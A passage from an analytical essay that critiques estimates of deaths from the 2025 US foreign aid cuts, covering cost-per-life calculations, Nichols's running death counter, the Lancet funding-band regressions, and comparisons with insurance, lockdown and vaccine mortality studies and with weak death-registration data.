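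Obligations pose a different problem, because a commitment that the government fails to make in 2025 might have paid for food or drugs in 2026 or 2027. The 1.6 million is therefore a projection of future deaths if commitments do not recover, rather than an estimate of deaths in 2025.

The humanitarian price matters most when the base year is 2023, because humanitarian aid then accounts for half of the 510,000 deaths. Using the price from the Niger calculation would reduce that half from 255,000 to about 4,000.

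### Average and marginal dollars

The $3,457 figure is an average, calculated by dividing all the money by all the lives saved. A cut removes particular dollars, which can save more or fewer lives than the average. Economists call the effect of the particular dollars gained or lost the *marginal* effect.

In 2025, USAID's spending on HIV fell much more sharply than the number of people receiving PEPFAR-supported treatment. In March, Kenny and Sandefur expected an 18% cut to HIV funding and calculated that it could cause 200,000 deaths a year. USAID's HIV outlays fell by 34%, according to full-year accounts that the Center for Global Development analysed in April 2026. Scaling the forecast up in proportion would give nearly 380,000 deaths a year. But the Center's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* reports that PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.5 million people in 2025, only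 100,000 fewer than the year before.

PEPFAR kept buying drugs but cut its staffing by 22% and tested 67 million people, down from 84 million. Drugs are cheap compared with the rest of HIV care, and made up 16% of its cost in Uganda in 2022. Some governments also paid for services that PEPFAR dropped.

A rough calculation based on patients instead of dollars gives a much smaller death toll. If 8% of untreated people die each year, 100,000 fewer people on treatment means 8,000 deaths a year. Many more people, as many as 3.7 million according to quarterly reports, lost treatment for a while. If all of them had gone without drugs for three months and died at the same rate, that would add 74,000 deaths. The true number is probably lower, since 2.9 million of the 3.7 million were in South Africa, where others may have supplied the drugs, and some of the apparent drop came from clinics that failed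 to report.

The Center's researchers now expect that deaths in the 2025 fiscal year were "much lower" than they had forecast, except perhaps in humanitarian emergencies. They deserve credit for acknowledging this, but it is a serious failure for their formula. HIV spending was cut almost twice as deeply as they had predicted, yet the cut probably killed far fewer people than they had forecast.

Some of the harm will come later. PEPFAR's tests found 1.3 million people with HIV in 2025, down from 1.7 million in 2024, and many of the 400,000 it missed will go untreated until they are ill. The Center for Global Development's *PEPFAR’s Stable Numbers are Hiding Lost Progress* also points out that the number of patients had been growing. If it had grown by another 5%, a million more people would have been on treatment.

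The marginal effect can also be larger than the average. In Boston University's *Tracking Anticipated Deaths from USAID Funding Cuts* (2025), Brooke Nichols, a disease modeller at the university, gives the example of a country where USAID pays for half of the HIV budget. If that half covers the computer systems or staff for the whole programme, losing it could stop all the treatment. In humanitarian aid, the cuts fell heavily on new emergencies. From 21 January to the end of September 2025, the main US disaster account made only one new relief award of more than $2 million. An average over past spending can't measure the effect of leaving a new famine without any response.

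### A counter that adds 88 deaths an hour

Nichols built the best-known running total of deaths from the cuts. The first version, which covered HIV, went online on 28 January 2025, four days after the order to stop work. *Rapid development of an online tracker to communicate the human impact* (Nichols, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, other researchers had used five HIV models to estimate how many more people in sub-Saharan Africa would die within a year if all HIV treatment stopped for 90 days. Nichols multiplied their estimate by 47%, PEPFAR's share of HIV funding, and spread the deaths evenly over the year, which gave one adult death every 3.3 minutes.

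Impact Counter's *PEPFAR Program Impact Tracker* has since frozen at 159,272 adult deaths and 16,954 child deaths for the year to 24 January 2026. These totals appear to be calculated from fixed rates rather than counted. They match one adult death every 3.3 minutes and one child death every 31 minutes over the 525,600 minutes in a year. Rounding the adult interval to one decimal place could by itself shift the adult total by more than two thousand in either direction.

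The inputs are also rough. The estimate assumes that treatment stopped completely, which is worse than what happened in most places, since the government issued waivers and most patients kept or regained their drugs. It also assumes that the stop lasted 90 days, which is too short for the clinics whose funding ended permanently. Multiplying by 47% assumes that half the money pays for half the treatment, which Nichols says need not be true. Her team listed the waivers and the response of national governments among the unknowns, and said it would adjust the counter once it knew more about them.

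She later added tuberculosis, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and malnutrition. For the last three, she multiplies the difference between the death rates with and without treatment by the number of people USAID had been treating. For infectious diseases such as malaria, the models also include onward transmission. The full one-year total is 262,000 adult deaths and 518,000 child deaths, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH. HIV accounts for less than a quarter of the total and very few of the child deaths.

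A counter on a website can make a modelled estimate look like a measurement. In mid-June 2025, one such counter showed more than 340,000 deaths, rising by 103 an hour, according to the National Catholic Reporter. On 1 July, Fortune (2025) reported about 332,000, rising by 88 an hour. The total had fallen because the team revised the model. By the following January it had passed 750,000, and EWN's *The impact of Trump's foreign aid cuts, one year on* (2026) still gave the rate as 88 an hour, months after HIV treatment had largely recovered.

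The figure of "88 an hour" is a yearly total divided by the hours in a year. It gives a sense of scale and makes the total easy to compare with other causes of death, but it can't be used to work out how many people died in a given hour or month, or whether things are getting better. Nichols told the National Catholic Reporter that the error bars were wide, that she "just drew sort of a straight line", and that clinics usually hold about three months of drugs, so deaths might start slowly and then speed up. She also said that the model leaves out harm to the wider health system, which would push the toll up. She told GBH that she wanted to get numbers to people who could argue for a waiver or an end to the freeze. That was a sensible use of a quick estimate in January 2025, but it is harder to defend treating the same estimate a year later as a record of how many people had died.

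### Five forecasts for five programmes

The magazine *Asterisk* asked separate forecasters to estimate deaths from the cuts in five areas of USAID's work. Asterisk published these ranges:

| Programme | Deaths in the first year | Deaths over five years |
|---|---|---|
| HIV (PEPFAR) | 257,000–772,000 | 1.01–2.95 million (four years) |
| Tuberculosis | 98,000–184,000 | 900,000–2.5 million |
| Malaria | 43,000–90,000 | 250,000–410,000 |
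| Severe malnutrition | 79,000–89,000 | 300,000–338,000 |
| Water and sanitation | 5,850 | 26,930 |
| Total as published | 483,000–1.14 million | 1.48–6.24 million |

The low five-year total of 1.48 million seems to be a mistake. It includes only the four programmes other than HIV, while the high total includes all five. With HIV, the low total would be about 2.49 million.

Splitting the work up this way makes it easier to see where each forecaster is confident, and sometimes too confident. The malnutrition range is only 12% wide, and the water forecast has no range. Tuberculosis deaths grow much more than fivefold over the five years because untreated patients infect other people. Adding up the five low ends and the five high ends assumes that all five forecasts will be too high together or too low together. That is reasonable if the main uncertainty is how much money the government will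 restore, but not if the main uncertainties are five separate medical questions.

Funding was the main uncertainty for malaria. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Asterisk's series, the forecaster, Bruce Tsai, explained that he had reduced his figures because the US might restore funding or others might replace it. Without those reductions, he would have predicted 130,000 to 270,000 deaths in the first year. His judgement about politics therefore removed two-thirds of the deaths from his original estimate. Another reader thought the malaria and HIV forecasts should fall by more than 80% now that money for medicines was back. That is a guess, but it looks fairly good given the HIV treatment figures.

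### Better evidence for the effect: American health insurance

In July 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "51,000 Americans will die each year" because of the Republican budget bill, while President Trump said that "everyone's going to live". Sanders's number came from a bottom-up estimate that Penn LDI (2025), the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, had produced with Yale researchers at his and Senator Ron Wyden's request. It has four parts:

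| Change | People who lose coverage or benefits | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Medicaid (for people on low incomes) or subsidised marketplace insurance | 7.7 million | 11,300 |
| Loss of drug subsidies among poor patients on Medicare (mainly for over-65s) | 1.38 million | 18,200 |
| End of a minimum staffing rule for nursing homes | – | 13,000 |
| Expiry of expanded tax credits for insurance premiums | – | 8,811 |

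The item in the last row wasn't part of the bill. Rachel Werner, one of the researchers, told FactCheck.org that the right number for the law was 42,500 (*Big Beautiful Bill Projected to Lead to Preventable Deaths*, 2025).

The rows also imply very different risks. In the first, one person dies each year for every 680 who lose insurance, and in the second, one for every 76. A gap of that size is plausible, because the Medicare patients are mostly old and often ill, and they lose help paying for their medicines. But the gap also means that more than a third of the 51,000 deaths depend on a single study. Roberts, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Loss of subsidized drug coverage and mortality following Medicaid disenrollment*, scaled up their results from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to the 1.38 million people whom the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected to lose Medicaid.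 The scaling works only if those people would be about as sick, and as dependent on the subsidy, as the patients in the study.

The number of people who would become uninsured is also a forecast. The CBO later estimated that the House's version of the bill would leave 10.9 million more people uninsured, compared with the 7.7 million in the first row. At the same risk per person, that would raise the 11,300 deaths to about 16,000. Researchers at Harvard and the City University of New York had separately estimated 8,200 to 24,600 deaths from the Medicaid cuts, with a middle estimate of 16,642. Werner compares their range with only her group's 11,300, not the full 42,500.

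American hospitals generally have to treat emergencies whether or not the patient is insured, so it is not obvious that insurance saves lives. Comparing insured people with uninsured people does not settle the question, because those who choose to go without insurance may be healthier to begin with. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2019) uses a randomised mailing instead. In early 2017, the US tax authority planned to write to 4.5 million households that had paid a tax penalty for lacking insurance. It sent letters to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random, and the rest serve as a control group. Because chance decided who got a letter, the two groups should have been equally rich, healthy and careful on average.

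The letter had a small effect on insurance. Among people uninsured for part of the previous year, it raised the share who enrolled by 1.3 percentage points, or about one extra year of coverage for every 87 letters. But with millions of letters, small effects are detectable. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death over two years for every 1,648 people sent a letter.

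Most of those people ignored the letter, so the researchers divided the fall in deaths by the rise in coverage. This is the *instrumental variable* method, and it assumes that a letter could affect survival only by getting people insured:

effect of one month of coverage = (change in deaths per letter) ÷ (change in months of coverage per letter)

Goldin and colleagues estimated that each extra month of coverage reduced the risk of dying within two years by 0.17 percentage points. Multiplying by twelve suggests that a year of coverage would prevent one death for every fifty people, a surprisingly large effect. The interval around their estimate extends down to 0.03 points, or about one death prevented for every 280 people covered for a year, and they think values near that end are the most plausible, given earlier research. They also found signs that the first months of coverage matter more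 than later ones, in which case multiplying by twelve overstates the effect of a full year.

There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to the 2025 law. The study found no effect on deaths among children or younger adults. It measured the effect of taking up insurance that was already available, which may differ from the effect of a government taking insurance away from poorer people. People who feel unwell may also be more likely to act on a letter, so those who respond may gain more from insurance than the average person.

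Even so, this is far stronger evidence than anything behind the foreign aid totals. Critics can dispute the size of the effect or whom it applies to, but they can't easily attribute the difference in deaths to income or the quality of local hospitals. Earlier randomised studies of insurance, including one in Oregon, were too small to settle whether it reduced deaths. Even with 3.9 million letters, this study's central estimate is nearly six times the low end of its interval.

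### Do independent groups agree?

Davide Rasella, who coordinated a second *Lancet* study of aid cuts, responds to doubts about any one of these models by arguing that what matters in science is independent groups "converging in their estimates". He told Miolene (2026), in *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade’s end*, that the groups use different methods but are all talking about several million deaths. His own study projected 9.4 million to 22.6 million deaths by 2030. The article also cites the Center for Global Development's estimate of 1.6 million a year and Nichols's estimate of 787,000 so far.

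These numbers measure different things. Rasella's covers cuts by many Western donors over several years. Nichols's is below a million and covers one country's cuts to health programmes over one year. The 1.6 million is the highest of the Center's four figures, and the Center's researchers have since said that their forecast for 2025 was too high. Getting several million from Nichols's figure or the Center's requires assuming that deaths will continue at the same rate for years.

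The groups are also less independent than they seem. *Asterisk* drew on Kenny and Sandefur's estimates of how much funding would survive. Nichols and the Center both started from the roughly 20 million people on PEPFAR's treatment rolls and left out any replacement funding. The malaria alternative in the Center's price list comes from a comparison of mortality across countries, as the *Lancet* estimates do. In spring 2025 everyone was working from the same announcements. Rasella said in February 2026 that his team had first relied on the government's statement that it was ending 83% of programmes, and that newer estimates put the reduction below 40%. When several models share an assumption about the size of the cut, their agreement isn't evidence that the assumption is right.

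The estimates do differ in how they get the effect of aid. The *Lancet* studies use a regression, Nichols uses disease models, and the Center mostly uses the cost per life saved. If each method were badly wrong in its own way, we wouldn't expect all of them to find that ending the aid would kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. Their agreement is therefore decent evidence of what would happen if the aid ended, but weak evidence about how many people the actual cuts killed.

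The agreement is also looser underneath the totals. These are the forecasts for HIV:

| Forecast | HIV deaths |
|---|---|
| Asterisk | 257,000–772,000 in the first year |
| Center for Global Development, March 2025 | about 200,000 a year |
| Impact Counter | 176,000 in the first year |
| Clinton Health Access Initiative, July 2025 | 30,000 over five years |

The last of these, which the Center cites in its article on PEPFAR, averages 6,000 deaths a year, less than a hundredth of *Asterisk*'s upper figure. Nichols's overall total is still close to the middle of *Asterisk*'s range because she expects far more deaths among children from other diseases.

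Experiments in which many teams analyse the same data give some idea of how much results depend on the analyst. In the best-known experiment, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 models. About a quarter of the results showed a statistically significant reduction in support, about a sixth showed a significant increase, and the rest showed no clear effect. The organisers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained only a small part of the variation in results.

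The comparison with aid is imperfect because immigration may have little effect on attitudes to welfare, and when a true effect is near zero, small choices in the analysis can easily change the sign of the estimate. HIV drugs certainly keep people alive, so 73 competent teams would be unlikely to conclude that removing them saves lives. The teams could still disagree widely about how many deaths would follow, and the uncertainty interval published by any one team would not show that disagreement. When a blogger rebuilt the *Lancet* regression, the choice of funding bands made a large difference. Kenny and Sandefur alone got four estimates between 510,000 and 1.6 million, using one formula and one set of prices.

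## Choosing the world without the policy

Kenny and Sandefur doubled one of their estimates by comparing 2025 with 2024 instead of 2023. Researchers who forecast deaths have even more freedom, because they have to describe two futures, one with the policy and one without it.

### From a regression to 14 million deaths

Cavalcanti and colleagues made their forecast in two stages. First they projected each country's income, sanitation, health spending and other characteristics to 2030 from past data. Then they put those projections into the regression from the first half of their study, along with two paths for USAID funding, and compared the predicted deaths. Funding stayed at its 2023 level on one path, and on the other it fell by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026 to 2030. They ran 1,000 simulations of each path, varying the uncertain parameters each time.

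The paths differed by 1.78 million deaths in 2025 and about 2.45 million in each later year, or 14.05 million in total (uncertainty interval 8.5 to 19.7 million). About 87% of those deaths fall in those later years, when USAID has no funding in the model. Rubio's 83%, which the researchers treated as a share of funding, affects only the 2025 figure.

The paper describes this as "a worst-case scenario". A press release from UCLA, where one of the researchers works, called the projections "the most probable scenario". The paper's description is correct, and anyone who read only the press release would have mistaken an upper limit for a prediction.

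Cavalcanti and colleagues argue that wars or recessions could make their projected death rates wrong without invalidating the comparison, because the same events would occur with or without the cuts. That is reasonable for a drought that would have happened anyway, but not for events the cuts cause. If a health ministry finds replacement money, or an epidemic spreads because nobody is paying for surveillance, that happens only with the cuts, and the model leaves it out.

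### What the funding bands do to a forecast

The forecast uses "the same multivariate regression models" as the evaluation, so it groups USAID funding into four bands. A cut changes the forecast only if it moves a country into a lower band. The table applies an 83% cut to versions of the imaginary country of 10 million people, each with 100,000 deaths a year before the cut.

| USAID money per person | After the cut | Change of band | Money lost | Extra deaths a year |
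|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $0.32 | none (baseline) | $16m | 0 |
| $2.00 | $0.34 | low to baseline | $17m | 6,383 |
| $10.00 | $1.70 | high to baseline | $83m | 17,647 |
| $50.00 | $8.50 | none (high) | $415m | 0 |

The country that loses $415 million has no extra deaths, while the one that loses $83 million has nearly 18,000. Any country that began with more than about $42 per person would also have no extra deaths.

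In the published forecast, this problem affects only 2025, because ending USAID's funding puts every country in the baseline band. It would be worse in a forecast of a smaller cut. If funding fell by 40%, a country that had received $20 per person, about the average in the high band, would still get $12, and the forecast would show no extra deaths there. A country whose funding fell from $7.50 to $4.50 per person would drop a band, and the forecast would show 7% more deaths. When researchers add up 133 countries, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but not necessarily completely.

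The researchers used bands because they are easier for policymakers to use and limit the influence of outliers in "existing or extrapolated data", according to a passage from their appendix quoted in *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*. They also report similar results for the past when they entered funding as a continuous amount. A forecast using continuous funding would have avoided the thresholds.

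The steps are visible in a later forecast by members of the same group. Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues (2026), in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, estimated how many deaths new taxes could prevent if the proceeds went to aid for 59 poor countries. A 2% tax on billionaires would raise $217.5 billion a year, and a tax on financial transactions would raise $234 billion. Yet in the model, each tax prevents 5,670,565 deaths in 2029 and 5,810,847 in 2030. The extra $16.5 billion prevents no additional deaths in those years, presumably because it doesn't move any country into a higher band. In 2028, while the money from both taxes is still being phased in, the transaction tax prevents 1.2 million more deaths than the billionaire tax.

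### Cuts by every donor

In February 2026 the group published a study of aid from all donors in *The Lancet Global Health*. It covered 93 countries with 6.3 billion people, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, and associated high levels of aid with 23% lower mortality overall and 39% lower mortality among under-fives. It had two forecasts:

- In the mild scenario, aid falls by 10.6% a year, the average for 2024 and 2025 according to AAP's *21 Asian Countries Among 93 Worldwide at Risk*. The model predicts 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030.
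- In the severe scenario, which Barreix Sibils and colleagues describe as cutting aid "to minimal levels", it predicts 22.6 million.

*US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* (Collins, 2026) reports uncertainty intervals of 6.2 to 12.6 million and 16.3 to 29.3 million excess deaths for two scenarios. The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of scenario affects the estimate more than the model's statistical uncertainty does.

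ISGlobal, which led the work, has described that choice inconsistently. Its *Global Aid Cuts Could Reverse Decades of Progress in Health and Development* (2025) warned of more than 22 million deaths "if current trends continue". Seven months later, *The Retreat in Global Development Assistance and its Impact on Mortality*, by two members of its policy staff (Fanjul and García-Vaz, 2026), said the mild scenario was the closest to the current path. By that reading, the earlier figure was 2.4 times too high.

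Aaron Brown argues in Reason that the all-donor study contradicts the first study, of USAID alone. USAID provided around a sixth of the world's aid at its peak, yet the group credits it with a 15% reduction in mortality and all donors together with only 23%. Brown writes that these two reductions "can't both be right". The forecast number of deaths also fell, from 14 million when one agency closed to 9.4 million when every major donor made cuts.

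The percentages are less contradictory than they look, because each compares a study's top band with its bottom band, and countries in the bottom band still receive aid. Barreix Sibils and colleagues, who found a similar 24% reduction for all donors, put countries in the bottom band if they received up to $12.34 per person and in the top band if they received at least $52.13. A country that got $10 per person from USAID and nothing from anyone else would be in the top band of the USAID study but the bottom band of theirs. Their 24% therefore isn't the whole effect of aid, and it makes little sense to treat the 15% as a share of it.

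Comparing deaths per dollar is fairer. Barreix Sibils and colleagues assume that relevant aid to the 59 countries they study falls from $76.7 billion in 2023 to $33.6 billion in 2030. Based on the yearly cuts they list, those countries would lose about $170 billion between 2026 and 2030. USAID paid out roughly $34 billion in the 133 countries in 2021, so closing it would, by coincidence, remove about the same amount over those five years.

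| 2026–30 | USAID closed | All donors make gradual cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 133 | 59 |
| Money lost | about $170bn | about $170bn |
| Extra deaths | 12.3m (7.5–17.1m) | 7.6m (5.5–9.7m) |
| Money lost per death | about $14,000 | about $22,000 |

For the same money, the USAID forecast has about 60% more deaths. The difference in samples should, if anything, have the opposite effect, because the 59 countries are poorer on average and Cavalcanti and colleagues found that aid had stronger effects in poorer countries. USAID may have spent its money better than the average donor, but the gap is also another reason to think that the USAID estimate includes some of the effects of other donors' work. Brown is right that the results are hard to reconcile, but he goes too far in saying that they can't both be right, because their intervals overlap.

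The group has also become more cautious about causation. In 2025 it claimed "strong support for a causal relationship". In October 2026 Barreix Sibils and colleagues wrote that their results "should not be interpreted as evidence of causality", although they still report "averted deaths".

All three forecasts also assume that without the cuts, aid would have stayed at its 2023 level until 2030. But 2023 was a record year, with $250.3 billion from all donors. Aid fell by about 6% in 2024, before the Trump administration took office, and the all-donor forecasts include deaths attributed to that decline. The estimated death tolls would be lower if the forecasts used a more ordinary year as the baseline.

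### Replacement funding and adaptation

Four measures of the American withdrawal give very different ideas of its size.

| What fell | By how much |
|---|---|
| USAID programmes, as announced in March 2025 | 83% |
| US funding for health aid in 2025 | 67% |
| USAID's overall funding, as estimated by early 2026 | nearly 40% |
| US development budget for 2026, compared with the base budget for 2024 | 23% |

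The 67% comes from *Financing the transition*, an article on how poorer countries can keep disease control going. The nearly 40% comes from the all-donor study, as reported by CIDRAP, and the 23% from Fanjul and García-Vaz. These figures cover different funds and dates, so they can all be correct. All are lower than the 100% cut that the *Lancet* forecast assumes from 2026. USAID closed, but the State Department took over its remaining work. If deaths rose in proportion to the money lost, a 40% cut would cause about a million deaths a year by the forecast's estimates, rather than 2.45 million.

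The administration asked for much deeper cuts in 2026 than Congress passed. But the government doesn't always spend the money Congress approves. In the 2025 fiscal year, the global health account lost only $500 million of its $10 billion budget, according to the Center for Global Development, yet new commitments for health were 33% lower than the year before. Barreix Sibils and colleagues cite a projection that total US aid in 2026 will be 58.5% below its 2023 level.

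Some programmes also continued or were restored. The Center found that the list of cancelled awards sent to Congress in March 2025 was incomplete and that the cancellations could be reversed. In August, awards worth at least $21.8 billion were still active, though officials were closing many of them. Some of the remaining awards covered work that cancelled ones had done, such as improving the supply of HIV drugs in Kenya.

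Recipient governments replaced some of the money. Nigeria's lawmakers added $200 million to the health budget, after American health aid fell by what the Center estimates was about $500 million. South Africa pledged extra money to keep people on HIV treatment. The Center calls Nigeria's response "fairly exceptional" among countries with similar incomes, and Barreix Sibils and colleagues describe such efforts as few and modest. Other rich countries are cutting their own aid, so they are unlikely to make up the difference.

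The Center's dollar-based estimates are explicitly "gross", meaning they ignore any replacement, so it makes sense to subtract the deaths that new money prevents. In CNN's *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, Lee Crawfurd similarly criticized the all-donor forecast for not modelling philanthropy or the responses of poorer countries' governments.

How much to subtract for replacement funding is less obvious when a forecast is based on a regression. When health aid arrives, a government may move some of its own health budget elsewhere, which economists call *fungibility*. A rate ratio estimated from past aid already reflects this, because it measures what the aid achieved after governments had moved their money. If governments move that money back when the aid stops, losing aid has the same size of effect as gaining it, and subtracting the replacement would count it twice. The estimate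 should be lower only if governments put back more than they had moved, and it should be higher if they respond more slowly than they did when the aid arrived. A government that had years to adjust to new aid may have only weeks to adjust to losing it.

Adaptation can also postpone harm. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International, told CNN that aid groups were taking money from education to pay for food, and that families were selling their assets, borrowing too much and taking children out of school. These choices may keep people alive this year but leave them poorer later, perhaps after 2030, when the forecasts end.

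### Lockdowns and voluntary caution

Both governments and ordinary people adapted to the COVID-19 pandemic. The best-known estimate of what government restrictions achieved assumes that people would not have adapted without them.

Flaxman, Mishra, Gandy and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, calculated that restrictions in 11 countries had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020 (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million). They worked backwards from recorded deaths to infections some weeks earlier, and from these estimated the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. In their model, that number could change only when a government introduced a measure, such as closing schools, banning public events or ordering a lockdown. They attributed an 81% reduction in transmission to lockdowns.

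For the counterfactual, the researchers removed the measures and left the reproduction number at its starting value of nearly four, so the epidemic slowed only as the virus ran out of people to infect. The 11 countries had about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths is about 0.8% of the population. If the virus killed around 1% of those it infected, most people would have had to catch it by early May, whereas the researchers estimated that 3% to 4% actually had.

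People would probably not have kept going to work and to bars as usual while that happened. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that transmission would have fallen even without government action, and that their counterfactual would therefore overestimate deaths. The 3.1 million compares what happened with a Europe in which nobody reacted to the epidemic, so it is not an estimate of what government orders achieved.

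Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) argued in *Nature*, which had published the study, that governments had introduced their measures too close together for the data to show which ones worked. Their clearest example was Sweden, where the epidemic slowed without a lockdown. In the model, Sweden's ban on public events had a large effect that similar bans did not have elsewhere. This was possible because the model allowed the effect of the last measure in each country to differ from the average. In a published reply, Flaxman and colleagues defended that feature and maintained that lockdowns had a large effect.

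Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) then applied the model and another Imperial College London model to 14 European countries. The second model used data on people's movements instead of the dates of government measures, and it fitted the data better. In it, lockdowns had little or no benefit, because transmission had typically fallen a long way before they began. That is good evidence against giving lockdowns nearly all the credit. But people may have moved around less because of earlier measures, such as school closures, so the result doesn't show that they would have stayed at home without any government action.

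In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), Goolsbee and Syverson had a better way to separate the effects of orders from those of voluntary caution. They used mobile phone data to compare visits to similar American businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. The data cover business visits rather than transmission, and the United States rather than Europe, but they make a counterfactual with no voluntary caution look very unrealistic.

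### Two estimates for vaccines

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million in its sensitivity analyses.

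Accounting for the different periods the studies cover makes their disagreement larger. Watson and colleagues studied the year ending on 8 December 2021, when the Omicron variant had just appeared. Ioannidis and colleagues included nearly three more years and estimated that 57% of the deaths averted came in the Omicron period. That leaves about 1.1 million averted deaths for roughly the period that Watson and colleagues studied. Watson and colleagues also left out China, so their larger figure covers fewer people.

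A difference in scope explains a little of the gap. Watson and colleagues included 4.3 million deaths averted because vaccinated people infected fewer others or because hospitals were less crowded. Ioannidis and colleagues counted only the direct protection of vaccinated people. Excluding the indirect benefits leaves 15.5 million against about 1.1 million, a ratio of 14 to 1. The choice of death data matters too, since Watson and colleagues' total fell from 19.8 million to 14.4 million when they fitted their model to officially recorded COVID-19 deaths instead of excess deaths.

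Most of the remaining gap comes from assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died. The calculation by Ioannidis and colleagues is essentially:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share infected × risk of death if infected × vaccine effectiveness

They assumed that vaccines prevented 75% of deaths before Omicron and 50% afterwards. Suppose a million older people are vaccinated, and the virus would kill 2% of those who caught it without the vaccine. At 75% effectiveness, vaccination averts 3,000 deaths if a fifth of them catch the virus and 12,000 if four-fifths do. Doubling the risk of death doubles both figures. Two teams that agree on how well the vaccine works could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of eight, if their assumptions differ fourfold on infections and twofold on the risk of death.

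Ioannidis and colleagues based the share infected on estimates of actual infections. Vaccines had slowed the spread for at least part of 2021, so the resulting total of lives saved is probably too low. Watson and colleagues simulated the epidemic without vaccines but kept contact between people at its actual level throughout. Many governments had lifted restrictions in 2021 because people were vaccinated. In the simulation, governments still lift them, although nobody is vaccinated and the Delta variant is spreading, and 31.4 million people die in a year. With that many deaths, governments would have brought restrictions back and many people would have chosen to stay at home, so the estimate of 19.8 million lives saved is probably too high.

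## Checking the projections against recorded deaths

Cavalcanti and colleagues projected 1.78 million extra deaths in 2025 (uncertainty interval 0.97 to 2.50 million), including 690,000 among children under five. That year is over, so it should be possible to compare the forecast with the deaths that occurred, but so far nobody has managed to. Crosscheck's *Did Musk’s USAID Cuts Cause Over a Million Deaths, Mostly Black?* (2026), a fact-check from 3 December, found that no authoritative body had published a confirmed death count by the end of November. Crosscheck still rated the claim of "over a million deaths" "Mostly True" because projections had reached that number. But projections can't confirm their own accuracy, and many of the countries that depended most on USAID don't register most of their deaths.

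### Where death data come from

In *Mortality among populations affected by armed conflict in northeast Nigeria*, Checchi, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how many people had died because of the Boko Haram insurgency. One obstacle was that Nigerian registrars recorded only about 10% of deaths as of 2017, whereas in a rich country a doctor certifies nearly every death and an official registers it, usually within weeks. Nigeria had also not held a census since 2006, so they couldn't be sure how many people lived in the region.

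Where registers fail, demographers rely on household surveys. Interviewers ask each woman for a *birth history*, which records when each of her children was born and when any of them died. A few thousand histories are enough to calculate child mortality for several past years. But in Borno, the state at the centre of the insurgency, Nigeria's national survey replaced 39% of its sampled areas because they were too dangerous to visit. Families also leave out some deaths, especially those of newborn babies. Checchi and colleagues calculated that if their surveys had missed half of the child deaths, the true toll among young children would be about twice their estimate.

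Surveillance sites give quicker results. Field workers visit the same households every few months and record each birth and death. But the sites cover small areas and need ongoing funding to pay the field workers.

Checchi and colleagues combined 70 local surveys with data on food prices, vaccination and the presence of aid groups. They estimated 908,100 deaths (interval 596,200 to 1,399,300) in three northern Nigerian states between April 2016 and December 2019. About 490,900 of these were excess deaths, but that number ranged from 85,400 to 551,000 depending on what they assumed conditions would have been without the crisis. New Lines Magazine's *The Zero People Who Died After USAID Was Dismantled* reports that HIV care collapsed across northern Nigeria in early 2025, including in Borno's camps for displaced people. So even before the USAID cuts, researchers could not count deaths well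 in one of the places where the cuts are most likely to have killed people.

Research institutes fill the gaps with models. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle produces the Global Burden of Disease (GBD), which has a death rate for every country and year, whether or not anyone measured it. The United Nations publishes its own estimates for children, and the two can differ a lot. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses such figures to decide on grants. Its *Guidance on Burden* (2025) found that the UN's estimates of child mortality were 30–40% higher than IHME's in some Nigerian states. For malaria deaths among young children in Chad, the UN's estimate was about 2.5 times as high as IHME's.

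Estimates of past deaths can change too. In 2016, a revision of the UN's HIV model cut the estimated number of adolescents who died of AIDS in 2012 from 98,500 to 43,400, according to *Taking a critical look at the UNAIDS global estimates* (2017). AIDS fell from the second most common cause of death among adolescents to the eighth, mainly because of changes to the model.

### Regressions on modelled deaths

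The *Lancet* study of USAID took its death rates from the GBD, so its reasoning may be circular. If modellers estimate deaths partly from a country's income, a researcher who compares those estimates with income will find a relationship that the modellers built into them.

For children under five, the GBD's model starts from income per head, the average schooling of women, and the death rate from HIV. *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality and life expectancy, 1950–2017* lists these three variables for the 2017 edition, and *National and subnational burden of under-5, infant, and neonatal mortality in Ethiopia* describes nearly the same set for 2019. The *Lancet* data run to 2021, so they come from a later edition, which probably works similarly. Cavalcanti and colleagues list income per head and literacy among their controls, and their results also include primary education.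 Two of the GBD's three inputs therefore reappear in the regression in some form.

Aid isn't one of the GBD's inputs, but this overlap can still affect the estimate for aid. Suppose nobody has measured child deaths in a country for ten years. Its income rises over that time, so its modelled death rate falls, and USAID's spending there rises too. Because the regression includes income only as above or below the median, it can wrongly attribute some of the fall to aid. This matters much less where good surveys exist, because the GBD follows them closely.

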